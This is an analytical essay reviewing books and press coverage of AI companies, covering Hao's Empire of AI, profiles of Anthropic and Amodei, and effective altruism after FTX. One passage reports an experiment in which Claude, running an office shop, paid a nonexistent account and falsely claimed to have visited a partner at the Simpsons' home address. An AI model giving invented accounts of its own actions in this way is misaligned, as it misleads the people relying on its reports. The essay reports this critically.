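Slobodian's point about middlemen could strengthen Hao's argument, since outsourcing firms like Sama and governments eager for foreign investment look much like the intermediaries he describes. The point about pleasure and profit is harder for her to answer. Okinyi's situation had something in common with colonial labour, but an American who uses ChatGPT and has a pension invested in Microsoft is in a very different position. Hao places both under the same empire, which makes it harder to see who is losing and who is gaining.

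Dessewffy adds that the only historical parallel Hao develops is the British East India Company, and that even this one is sketchy. Hao told Hendrix that the company began with trade, gained political power and then ruled India for a couple of hundred years with the Crown's support. In fact, it ruled large parts of India for about a century, from the 1750s to 1858, by collecting taxes and commanding an army of more than 200,000 men, and OpenAI does neither. Hao acknowledges in the book that AI companies don't use the open violence of colonial empires. But those empires used violence to make people obey, so leaving it out greatly changes the comparison.

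Transformer's reviewer finds some of Hao's comparisons distasteful, especially one with the cotton gin, which separated cotton fibre from seeds and made slavery more profitable in the American South. The reviewer thinks such comparisons risk trivialising slavery. Hao is right about the history, though. The cotton gin is a reasonable example of a labour-saving machine that made life worse for the people doing the work, but one example is poor evidence of how common that outcome is.

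The analogy also affects what Hao expects to happen next. She likes to end speeches with the line "when people rise, empires fall." Slobodian replies that empires fall for many reasons and that nation states usually replace them, which would suggest relying more on governments. But Hao had largely given up on the US government by 2025, and she puts her hope in unions, lawsuits and local protests.

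In May 2026 Hao told Cadwalladr that the empire was "beginning to crumble" and cited OpenAI's decision to close its video tool Sora. She said the closure was due to a shortage of computing power, worried investors and too few users. She attributed all three to grassroots action, counting the lack of users as "collective consumer action". If people who lose interest in a product count as resisting an empire, almost any business failure can confirm the theory. Six months later, investors were still eager to buy Anthropic's shares. But some of the resistance is real. Hao says protests in the United States stalled more than $100 billion of data centre projects in 2025.

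### AGI, catastrophe and economics

Hao's case against AGI is the weakest part of her argument. She says AGI has no firm meaning because scientists don't agree on what intelligence is. Transformer answers that most definitions, including OpenAI's, depend on what a system can do. One can test whether a machine does an accountant's job without first agreeing on what intelligence is. A vague definition is a good reason to distrust a company that announces it has reached AGI, but it doesn't make powerful systems less likely.

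She also told Scientific American that roughly 75% of experienced researchers outside the industry think we are not on the path to AGI. She probably had in mind a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey question was narrower than her claim, since companies can also invent new methods. She also considers AGI a matter of faith, which makes it odd for her to cite researchers' forecasts of it. AI's progress since then, especially in writing software, has weakened her claim.

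On catastrophe, Hao said she doesn't believe AI will develop "some kind of agency of its own". But Omohundro's argument about goals and resources doesn't require that, because it also applies to a goal that people give a system. Hao added that nobody should build systems that take agency away from people, so she opposes the same project as Yudkowsky and Soares for different reasons.

Hao's argument is stronger when she asks how much certain harm people should accept now for a speculative benefit later. The promise of future cures doesn't make Okinyi's pay fair. However, this doesn't justify ignoring speculative harm, and Transformer complains that she treats catastrophic risk as a distraction. It also says she barely mentions the harm people can do with models anyone can download, although she favours openness.

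Hao's economic argument comes from *Power and Progress*, in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology often enriches the powerful first. Transformer's reviewer objects that technology has raised life expectancy and living standards throughout society over time. Both can be true, as they were in the Industrial Revolution, when British workers waited decades to benefit. Acemoglu and Johnson credit unions and political reform for much of the eventual improvement. A fair account of AI would need both the delay that Hao emphasises and the gains that her reviewer emphasises, including the benefits that people already get from AI.

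As an alternative, Hao recommends small systems for particular tasks. One of her examples is the speech recognition that Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand, built for the Māori language with the community's consent. She also praises AlphaFold, but DeepMind built it with Google's money while pursuing AGI, so her best example came from the pursuit she condemns. Science News' *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?* is favourable to the book but calls her plan for change "a little rudimentary".

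### Why critics admire it

The National Book Critics Circle (2026) gave *Empire of AI* its nonfiction award in March 2026. Christoph Irmscher, who chaired the committee, said Hao showed "how altruistic ideas turned into a naked quest for dominance". The judges assessed the book's quality and had no reason to repeat Hao's interviews, so the award doesn't verify her facts.

More tellingly, people who disagree about AI risk admire the same parts of the book. Deck, who agrees with Hao that AI is already causing harm, finds her most convincing when she writes about particular places and people. Transformer, which rejects much of her argument, calls the reporting "exemplary" and says she is at her best on the hidden workers. Her reporting shows that AI companies shifted some of the burdens of their work onto people with little power to refuse. Readers can accept this without believing that OpenAI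 is an empire or that AGI is a myth.

### Three related books

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who used to work at Google, prefer ridicule in *The AI Con* (2025). They call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines" because they think chatbots produce plausible language without understanding it. In Bishop's summary, investors who have spent billions need huge numbers of customers, so companies borrow ideas from science fiction to make their products sound irresistible and themselves almost godlike. This explains why a firm might exaggerate, and Bender and Hanna give useful examples of agencies and employers using AI where it works badly. But a con requires someone who knows the claim is false, and Hao found many people who believed it. Bender and Hanna's description of chatbots also does little to explain why the systems became so much more useful.

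*More Everything Forever* (2025), by Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, focuses on what technology billionaires believe. It covers superintelligence, colonies on Mars, immortality, and effective altruists' concern for people in the distant future. Becker thinks these ideas all rest on a faith that technology can overcome every limit, and that this faith reduces social problems to engineering problems and makes the richest engineers seem indispensable. He is most persuasive on space, where the physical obstacles are clear. Mars has toxic soil, dangerous radiation and no breathable air. He can't dismiss superintelligence in the same way, because no known law of physics prevents a machine from outperforming people.

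Garrison Lovely, a journalist on the political left, criticises the companies as harshly as Hao does but thinks they might succeed. *Obsolete* (2026) describes their goal as a machine that produces labour. By focusing on work, Lovely avoids the argument over what intelligence is. If such a machine works, its owners will no longer need most people's labour, and workers will lose the bargaining power it gives them. Lovely thinks safety researchers have focused too narrowly on technical solutions, while many critics have been too quick to dismiss the technology. Even a system that does exactly what its maker intends could do great harm if competition rewards companies for replacing people or governments race to deploy it.

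Lovely considered milder policies, partly for fear of seeming naive, before deciding that the companies should stop. The main precedent in *Obsolete* is the Nuclear Freeze campaign of the 1980s, which Lovely credits with changing Ronald Reagan's position on arms control. Historians disagree about how much the campaign contributed to that change, and Reagan also had a willing partner in Mikhail Gorbachev.

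## How has the press portrayed Anthropic?

Karen Hao thinks Anthropic joined the race its founders had warned about. Reporters who visit the company usually ask its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about that criticism, and most have written about Anthropic more warmly than Hao has. Four long profiles show how coverage changed as the company grew: Roose's *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* (2023) in The New York Times, Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* in Time, Alex Kantrowitz's profile of Amodei for the newsletter Big Technology, and Lewis-Kraus's *What Is Claude?* in The New Yorker.

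| Profile | Access | Anthropic at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Roose, 2023 | Several weeks at headquarters, including product meetings | 160 employees, over $1 billion raised |
| Perrigo, 2024 | Three days at headquarters, two hours with Amodei, interviews with nine senior employees | About 500 employees, over $7 billion raised |
| Big Technology, 2025 | An interview with Amodei at headquarters, and more than two dozen interviews in all | Over 1,000 employees, a $61 billion valuation |
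| Lewis-Kraus, 2026 | Visits from May 2025, with a chaperone, to a building where outsiders may enter two of the company's ten floors | A $350 billion valuation |

### From frightened engineers to a chatbot with a shop

Anthropic invited Roose to visit after he had a frightening conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. He expected cheerful talk about curing diseases, but the employees "were more interested in scaring me". One said he often had trouble falling asleep because of AI. Another put the chance of a rogue AI destroying humanity within ten years at 20%. Some compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, and Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb was popular in the office. Neither Perrigo nor Kantrowitz mentions the book, so Roose may have done much to make it famous as a clue to Anthropic.

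Roose came to find Anthropic employees' anxiety reassuring, and wished the previous generation of technology founders had worried as much. He also admitted that he had "no clue" whether Claude was as safe as Anthropic said. His article is good evidence that the employees were worried, because so many of them told him so, but it can't show that their worry made Claude safer.

Roose and Perrigo both tell a story that flatters Anthropic. The company had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, but didn't release it. Roose writes that employees feared people would misuse it. Perrigo writes that Amodei wanted to avoid setting off a race, and that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Both reasons may be true, though they seem to come only from people at Anthropic. Delaying the release didn't prevent a race, and the false rumour about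 Anthropic's plans that Mallaby reported may even have hastened one.

By 2025 Amodei sounded more impatient than frightened. Kantrowitz built his profile around the death of Amodei's father in 2006 from a rare illness. Within four years, a new treatment changed that illness from 50% fatal to 95% curable. Amodei moved from physics to biology, and then to AI because biology seemed to need thousands more researchers than it had. He told Kantrowitz that he gets "really angry" when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down, and that he warns about the risks so that nobody has to slow down. The profile corrects the impression a reader might get from Roose that dread rules the company. But as with the stories about Demis Hassabis's childhood, it explains why Amodei wants cures quickly without showing that it is safe to hurry.

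Later reporters spent more time on Claude itself, which Roose had found "dull and preachy" in 2023. In the Wired feature *If Anthropic Succeeds, a Nation of Benevolent AI Geniuses Could Be Born*, Levy (2025) wrote about Amanda Askell, who has a doctorate in philosophy and looks after Claude's personality. She had decided that an AI should be flexible and not come across as morally rigid.

Lewis-Kraus found that Anthropic's employees gossip about Claude the way other companies' staff gossip about executives. He described an experiment in which Claude ran a small shop in the office lunchroom. It made payments to an account that didn't exist, accepted discount codes employees had invented, and lost 17% of its net worth in one day by selling tungsten cubes too cheaply. It also insisted it had visited a business partner at the home address of the TV family the Simpsons. The episode shows readers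 how strange and unreliable these systems could be in early 2025, which quotes from worried engineers can't easily convey.

Lewis-Kraus was willing to believe that none of Anthropic's founders had wanted to start a company, but thought the claim looked "a little silly in retrospect". The New Yorker introduced his article with his remark that nearly everyone he met at Anthropic had integrity. One reader, an academic author, was much less forgiving and complained that Lewis-Kraus had left out the $1.5 billion settlement over books that Anthropic had pirated, nine of which the reader said were their own.

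### Should people who fear the technology build it?

Briefly's *The Only Thing Standing Between Humanity and AI Apocalypse Is ... Claude?* quotes a 2026 Wired passage that describes Anthropic as "locked in a paradox" because the company leads the large AI companies in studying how models go wrong, but builds more powerful ones as aggressively as its rivals do. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, had raised the objection more directly in 2023, when he told Roose that if developers really believe language models could end humanity, the only responsible thing is to stop building more advanced ones.

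Amodei told Roose that researchers can't study the dangers of the most capable models without having those models. Anthropic's founders had considered using other companies' systems but decided they needed to build their own. Amodei added that if Anthropic never released anything, the public would be left with less safe products.

He also argued that the same advances can make a model both more dangerous and easier to control. His example was *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written list of principles. A second model checks how well the first follows them and corrects it. This works only if the models understand language well enough to recognise a violation, so a more capable model can be better at correcting itself.

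His last answer was the moral argument that if everyone with a conscience refused to build AI, only people without one would build it. Roose found this the least convincing, partly because it assumes that Anthropic's motives will stay pure when prioritizing safety starts to drive customers away. Another weakness is that any lab can make the same argument, as Sam Altman did when he recruited people to OpenAI. The argument from research is stronger, but it only justifies having powerful models to study, not selling them or trying to have the best ones.

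When Perrigo visited in 2024, Amodei put more weight on what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic had promised not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safety measures, and he hoped competitors would feel pressure to do the same. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies, which is the best evidence that a cautious competitor can influence the others. But Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, pointed out that all these promises were voluntary and that companies could easily abandon them for profit. He wanted governments to make sure companies didn't set their own limits.

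Amodei also told Perrigo what might change his mind. If aligning AI turns out to be easy, Anthropic should press ahead and focus on preventing misuse. If it is hard, Anthropic should focus on the necessary breakthroughs. If it is nearly impossible, Anthropic should gather "very strong evidence" and warn governments of a clear and present danger. He didn't think such a warning would be credible in 2024. His position is therefore more open to evidence than Liang's criticism suggests, but Perrigo reports no standard that outsiders could use to judge when the evidence is strong enough.

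In a 2026 essay on his website, Amodei wrote that Congress can take several years to pass a law, and that in the same time AI might go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". That is a good reason to take precautions without waiting for legislation, and for a worried developer to give legislators more time.

Anthropic's founders tried to protect their purpose through the company's legal structure. Its directors are allowed to balance profit against a public mission, and a separate trust, whose members own no shares, was due to choose three of the five directors by November 2024. Perrigo thought this still left power with a small group that answers to nobody outside. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who invested early in Anthropic, told Kantrowitz that Amodei had promised to run a very small company, but "now it's a very large company, and now it's a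 normal company."

Kantrowitz also quotes a message, obtained by Wired, that Amodei wrote to staff about taking money from Gulf states. Amodei said that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. The message is especially useful because he was explaining a compromise to his own employees rather than defending the company to a reporter.

### Safety as a brand and as a way to shape the rules

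Critics are right that safety is part of Anthropic's marketing, and its executives have said so themselves. Jack Clark, its policy chief, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet is that "a safer technology makes more money". Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credited safety with helping to win over large businesses. In a spring 2026 Wall Street Journal article, republished by To Vima, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin reported that people inside the company call its strategy the "healthy alternative". Amodei had compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product. Anthropic had also run Super Bowl advertisements mocking adverts in chatbots, soon after OpenAI decided to introduce them.

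The concern may still be sincere, but Anthropic has a commercial reason to make its rivals look reckless.

The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* went further and treated the warnings themselves as marketing. Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", a long essay on the dangers of AI, in January 2026, and Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days later. The timing is weak evidence that the essay helped raise the money, because investors almost certainly began negotiating a deal of that size before they could read it. They also had the company's sales to consider, which by Amodei's account had grown tenfold a year.

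Other critics accuse Anthropic of *regulatory capture*, meaning that it uses fear to get rules that suit it and burden its competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, called this a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes the accusation and a reply from Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. She said the company talks about risks so much because people have to make them manageable before they can enjoy the benefits. Dario Amodei had already told Perrigo that it was "just not true" that much of what Anthropic advocated would help large companies.

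Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it". Amodei told Kantrowitz that this was "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard", and that he had never said only Anthropic should build AI. Both men had money at stake. Amodei wanted the United States to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, which would mean fewer customers for Nvidia and hold back Chinese labs that compete with Anthropic. Their motives don't settle whether the restrictions were wise, since a good rule can also serve its advocate's interests.

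Amodei has conceded part of the critics' case. In a television interview, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman to make such decisions, and Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." Fortune reported the exchange. It also reported that Anthropic had given $20 million to a political group that supports AI regulation and opposes groups backed by OpenAI's investors.

The dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 is the hardest episode to explain as regulatory capture, because Anthropic antagonised the government that would write any rules by refusing to drop its limits on military use. Fortune's *Dario Amodei*, a page of its stories about him, includes a headline calling the refusal a "principled stand". Six days later, Fortune reported that the Pentagon had called Amodei a "liar" with a "God complex". Anthropic later sued the administration over the Pentagon's ban.

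The refusal fits the brand explanation better, since it also advertised the company's scruples. But nobody could be sure in February that customers would reward it. Fortune said in another headline that the Pentagon's action was "likely to crimp its growth", but nine months later Anthropic held the largest stock market listing on record.

### Why the founders left OpenAI

By Perrigo's count, Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned from OpenAI in late 2020, and seven more employees soon followed. Roose wrote in 2023 that they left because they thought OpenAI had become too commercial. Hao gives a fuller explanation in *Gods and Demons* (2025), the tenth chapter of *Empire of AI*. She writes that Amodei took the possibility of catastrophe far more seriously than Altman did, and so was alarmed by conduct that others might have considered normal for a chief executive, such as concealing parts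 of the Microsoft deal or telling people whatever would win their agreement. In her account, his concern about safety and his distrust of Altman were the same complaint. But she also thinks that both sides wanted to control AI and claimed a moral right to do so.

The founders have become blunter over time. In 2023, Daniela Amodei told Roose about a "vision" of training models with safety at the forefront. The following year, Dario Amodei told Perrigo that the departure came down to trust among the people who left, and declined to comment when asked whether he had distrusted those who stayed. TeamDay's *Inside Anthropic* (2024) quotes one co-founder as saying, "We just felt like it was our duty," in a conversation among the co-founders that Anthropic released in December 2024. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Dario Amodei began his answer with the scaling laws and said his group had been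 among the first to recognise their importance.

Amodei's tone had changed by 2025, when he told Kantrowitz that anyone working for a leader who is dishonest and insincere is "just contributing to something bad". In Bloomberg's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said he left because of distrust and dishonesty.

When he worked at OpenAI, Amodei already distrusted Altman. The notes he kept there named Altman as the problem, and an unnamed person who spoke to him in 2020 told Perrigo that Amodei distrusted both Altman and Greg Brockman. A sceptic could still say that the story became harsher as OpenAI became a more important rival. The board's accusation against Altman in 2023 also made it easier to criticise him in public.

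Hagey and Jin add less noble reasons, drawn from interviews with current and former employees of both companies. Amodei's quarrel with Brockman went back to 2016, when the two argued in a San Francisco group house about whether to tell the public how powerful AI might become. Amodei preferred to tell the government first. In 2018 he agreed to stay at OpenAI if Altman kept Brockman and Ilya Sutskever from being in charge. He then learned of a pact that allowed those two to remove Altman, and felt that it conflicted with Altman's promise to him.

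Many of the later fights were about power and credit. Amodei was angry when he learned that Altman and Brockman were meeting Barack Obama without him. He and his sister kept Brockman off the language-model project, and Amodei mortified its leading researcher, Alec Radford, by telling a staff meeting that Radford didn't want to work with Brockman. When Altman made Amodei a vice president in 2019, he emailed the board that Amodei had agreed not to "denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". Kantrowitz separately heard that Amodei disparaged such projects, so Altman isn't the only source for the complaint.

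When Altman came to Amodei's house in late 2020 to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. These terms support the claim, which colleagues made to Kantrowitz, that Amodei's concern for safety was a way to gain control of the company. But someone who thought the chief executive was misleading people about safety would also have wanted to report to somebody else. The Decoder concluded from Hagey and Jin's article that plenty of evidence supported the safety explanation, though the split "ran deeper than ideology". That seems right, and it means the founders' own account is incomplete but not false.

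Amodei left behind a memo about two kinds of AI company, one that sells products and one that works for the public good. He thought the ideal mixture was 75% public good and 25% market. Kantrowitz describes the same memo, so its existence is not in doubt. Historians can judge Amodei by this standard, which he set before he had a company to defend, though he doesn't seem to have said how to measure the percentages. In October 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders were splitting $200 billion almost evenly, or nearly $29 billion each. That is about as much as Brockman's stake in OpenAI, which they had considered too commercial.

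### The missing book

No established reporter appears to have published a book-length history of Anthropic alone. Roose's *The AGI Chronicles* covers it alongside OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Hao treats it mainly as an offshoot of OpenAI. The closest thing is St. John's *The Scaling Curve* (February 2026), whose description calls it "the definitive account" of Amodei's gamble.

Almost nothing is known about Claude St. John, whose first name matches that of Anthropic's chatbot, which may be a coincidence or a pen name. The book's NetGalley listing names no publisher and includes no author biography. According to the listing, St. John drew on research and Amodei's public statements; it mentions no interviews. The description also repeats Amodei's boast about the fastest-growing software company in history and attributes his departure from OpenAI entirely to his concern about the dangers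 of AI. A book based on these sources can usefully collect Amodei's statements over the years, but readers can't learn much from it about his quarrel with Brockman or the terms he set for staying, because he left those out of his public explanations.

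## Do journalists present safety concern as sincere, as hype or as ideology?

How journalists explain fear of AI depends a good deal on how they reported the story. Those who spent weeks with worried people mostly concluded that the fear was sincere. Those who read company announcements saw it as advertising, and those who followed the grants saw it as a well-funded ideology.

### Time spent with believers

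Gideon Lewis-Kraus profiled William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, for The New Yorker in August 2022. MacAskill was about to publish *What We Owe the Future*, which argues that people today have a duty to protect the enormous number who could live in the future. In a post excerpted in *Will MacAskill*, the blogger Scott Alexander joked about the book's extensive publicity, writing that if the point of a book is to have a public relations campaign, MacAskill was the greatest English writer since Shakespeare.

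In *The Reluctant Prophet of Effective Altruism*, Lewis-Kraus treats MacAskill's concern as sincere, but with some suspicion. After the two men swam in a freezing lake, Lewis-Kraus wondered whether MacAskill had planned the swim to seem spontaneous. Lewis-Kraus also found it "convenient" that moral philosophers and computer scientists had decided that people in their own fields were humanity's best guardians.

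Dissidents in effective altruism told Lewis-Kraus that the movement's leaders would say anything in public to maximise their impact. He thought some of this was paranoid, but he found a core group that controlled public messages. Its members had debated how to say that climate change was probably less important than runaway AI without sounding like "denialists or jerks". Their worry about sounding too extreme is some evidence against the view that effective altruists talk about AI catastrophe for publicity.

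Andrew Marantz's "Among the A.I. Doomsayers" ran in the same magazine in March 2024. Marantz spent time in the Bay Area with Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future, and with people in her circle who discuss how likely AI is to kill everyone. Covarrubias (2024), in an Effective Altruism Forum post also titled *Among the A.I. Doomsayers*, called the article honest, balanced and funny, and said it took no position on AI safety. Paul Crowley, who appears in the article, objected that Marantz had concentrated on the people instead of their ideas.

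Crowley's objection applies to a lot of sympathetic journalism about the movement, though in his 2019 book Tom Chivers at least tried to work out whether the danger was real.

### What changed after FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried was a student when he met MacAskill in 2013. MacAskill persuaded him to take a highly paid job and give the money away, which effective altruists call "earning to give". Bankman-Fried founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, and then a cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. In November 2022 both collapsed, and more than $8 billion of customers' money was gone. FTX's charitable fund had given over $160 million to effective altruist causes in less than nine months, and Bankman-Fried's companies had invested about $500 million in Anthropic.

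Some journalists were critical before FTX collapsed. Lewis-Kraus quoted the researcher Carla Zoe Cremer complaining that everybody now had to listen to Bankman-Fried because he had all the money. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (October 2022) called the movement's focus on distant catastrophes an ideology with a growing following among technology billionaires. But after the collapse, reporters had a crime to investigate, and former colleagues were willing to talk to them.

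The new tone soon reached coverage of AI. In a Wired essay that December, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, Timnit Gebru (2022) complained that the press was examining the movement's ties to Bankman-Fried while giving less attention to its influence on AI research. She argued that this influence was creating a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. But FTX's collapse can't explain all the scrutiny that followed. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and that release would probably have led reporters to ask who was paying for AI safety work even if FTX had survived.

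The most damaging investigation was TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, published in March 2023 and based on documents and interviews with seven people. TIME reported that at least three people warned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019, and that others warned Nick Beckstead, who later ran FTX's charitable fund, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions during an outside investigation, and Karnofsky didn't respond.

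TIME's best evidence is a document that Alameda executives prepared for a confrontation with Bankman-Fried in April 2018. It accused him of "gross negligence", of misreporting numbers and of lying for his own gain. He refused to step down, so four executives and about half of the 30 employees left. Naia Bouscal, an employee who left, said MacAskill had taken Bankman-Fried's side in a phone call with Alameda co-founder Tara Mac Aulay. Bouscal's account is weaker evidence because she learned about the call from Mac Aulay, a close friend.

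None of those who gave warnings had reported a specific crime or foreseen the fraud. A law firm hired by MacAskill's organisation, Effective Ventures, later found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud. That finding doesn't answer TIME's question of why the leaders kept promoting a man whose honesty his own colleagues had questioned. Even some members of the movement accepted the reporting. In *TIME article discussion*, a commenter who considered an earlier TIME investigation of sexual misconduct misleading found no major misrepresentations in this one.

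Michael Lewis, who had been following Bankman-Fried since before the collapse, gave a different account of the 2018 quarrel in *Going Infinite* (2023). In his version, it was largely about several million dollars' worth of cryptocurrency that had gone missing. The executives feared the worst, while Bankman-Fried expected the money to turn up, and it did after they left. Ben West, who quit at the same time, recalls thinking that the firm had already failed (*Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article*, 2023).

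These accounts can all be accurate, but Lewis's account makes the executives look too nervous. Finding the money also didn't refute their accusation that Bankman-Fried misled investors. Lewis published the book on the day the trial began, and a month later the jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. Many reviewers thought Lewis had been too easily charmed. His portrait is still useful on the question of sincerity because it shows someone who apparently took effective altruism seriously and also stole from his customers.

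The philosopher Leif Wenar offered a broader explanation in a later essay, *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*. He wrote that minor philosophers won over some billionaires and then came under their influence.

### Following the grants

Three reporters investigated the movement as a belief system in 2023. In March, Ellen Huet wrote in Bloomberg Businessweek about people harmed by the Bay Area's rationalist and effective altruist communities. Women described sexual harassment, and some AI researchers thought that stress about the apocalypse had contributed to psychotic breakdowns. Huet's article is good evidence that a small, intense community can be dangerous for its members, but it does little to show that their ideas are wrong. People who become ill from worrying about AI are also clearly sincere in their worry.

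In July, Nitasha Tiku of The Washington Post reported on student AI safety groups in a story that the Anchorage Daily News also ran, as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). Such groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in 18 months. Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz started, had spent nearly half a billion dollars on preparing people to work on the danger from AI. A fellowship paid student leaders up to $80,000 a year and up to $100,000 more for their groups' expenses.

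Gabriel Mukobi, who organised Stanford's AI safety group, published a recruitment plan to "funnel" the most promising students towards careers in the field. Because some people considered the subject disreputable, he planned not to approach professors who didn't share the group's views. Paul Edwards, who taught a Stanford class on human extinction, told Tiku that the movement's online forums worked like peer review but cut out academia. A group that works this way can become more certain without hearing from its best critics.

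Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the foundation had funded the subject because others were neglecting it, and compared this to its work on pandemics before the coronavirus. Tiku also included people who don't fit the ideology framing. Edwards's teaching partner, the epidemiologist Steve Luby, said nobody needed to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns.

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in Fortune, summarised an October report by Politico's Brendan Bordelon. He found that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. They included aides to the three senators who were helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation. Another fellow had worked at OpenAI immediately before joining the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal.

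A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such staff, but many of Bordelon's sources considered the arrangement a conflict of interest. Critics feared that the fellows would lead Congress to concentrate on distant risks instead of rules that would restrict companies now. Bordelon established who paid the fellows and where they worked, but he did not show that they had redirected legislation, which would have required finding a bill or hearing that changed because of them. For comparison, Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

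Academics have studied the same network. Crooked Timber's *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (2023) traces the network's funding and what that funding produced, and describes closely linked communities that draw people in through online forums and career advice. In a chapter posted by Prometheus Root, Karen Hao calls effective altruism the perfect Silicon Valley ideology.

The broadest version of the ideology framing is "TESCREAL", an acronym that Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made from the names of seven movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* accepts that the term draws attention to the philosophy behind many conversations in Silicon Valley, but objects to treating the movements as one ideology. The movements share history and members, but some people under the label want to build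 superintelligence as fast as possible and others want governments to ban it, so you can't predict from the label what a person will do about AI.

### The New York Times and Scott Alexander

Many rationalists already distrusted the press by then, mostly because of one article. Scott Alexander is the pen name of Scott Siskind, a psychiatrist whose blog, Slate Star Codex, was a favourite of rationalists and many people in technology. In June 2020 he learned that Cade Metz planned to print his surname in The New York Times. He said this could interfere with treating his patients and, because he had received death threats, put him in danger. He deleted the blog in protest, and thousands of supporters signed a petition. The Times replied that it tries to give readers accurate and relevant information about influential people, and his surname was already easy to find.

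By the time Metz's article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", appeared in February 2021, Alexander had left his job and revealed his own name. Metz presented the blog as a way to understand how people building AI thought, and reported that it hosted extreme views on race and gender. He also wrote that Alexander had aligned himself in a post with Charles Murray, whom Metz identified as a writer who had proposed a link between race and IQ.

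Alexander answered that the post was about poverty and that he had agreed with Murray about a guaranteed basic income. He compared the article to a joke summary of *The Wizard of Oz* in which a girl arrives in a strange land and kills the first person she meets. The comparison is partly fair, because the post wasn't about race and readers who knew Murray only from Metz's description would have assumed that it was. But Metz didn't invent the connection. Alexander did align himself with Murray in the post, and he mentioned heredity as one cause of class differences.

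The two sides also disagreed about the article's purpose. Metz was writing about an influential subculture and the people it associated with, which is a legitimate subject when its members fund and staff AI labs. Alexander's readers wanted someone to examine the blog's arguments. An objectionable commenter is some evidence about a blog's standards, but not about whether its author is right about AI.

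### Fear as advertising

People with opposite politics have dismissed talk of extinction as hype. AI ethicists such as Gebru call it a distraction from present harms, while Marc Andreessen, an investor who wants AI to advance faster, says it will slow the technology down. If these warnings were simply good for business, investors like Andreessen would have less reason to object to them.

Much of the early criticism of AI hype was commentary with little new reporting. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* said not everyone was being honest about AI's benefits and dangers. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* argued that effective altruism and its rival, effective accelerationism, give "a thin philosophical veneer" to Silicon Valley's usual motives. Both claims could be true of some executives, but outsiders can't easily prove motives or dishonesty.

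A few journalists checked particular claims. In 2023, Tristan Harris, a former Google designer who campaigns against harmful technology, and his colleague Aza Raskin gave a presentation on AI's dangers. According to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI*, Steven Levy attacked it in Wired as a way to start a panic. The reporter Kara Swisher questioned Harris about the claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* criticized Harris for offering comparisons, such as one with nuclear power, instead of evidence.

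Swisher was right to ask about the number. It came from a 2022 survey by Grace's group, in which only 162 people answered that question. However, Grace's next survey had responses from 2,778 researchers, and between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something equally bad. Most people she invited didn't reply, so the true share is uncertain. She had invited people who had published at leading academic conferences, many of whom weren't selling chatbots.

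Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic, makes the fullest hype argument in *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, published in June 2026. He argues that AI companies need investors and employers to believe that AI will inevitably replace workers, and that warnings of catastrophe help that sales pitch. A reverse centaur is a person conscripted to assist a machine. Progressive Geographies' *Cory Doctorow, The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI* (2026) gives the examples of a warehouse worker without bathroom breaks and a programmer who has to review impossible amounts of AI-written code.

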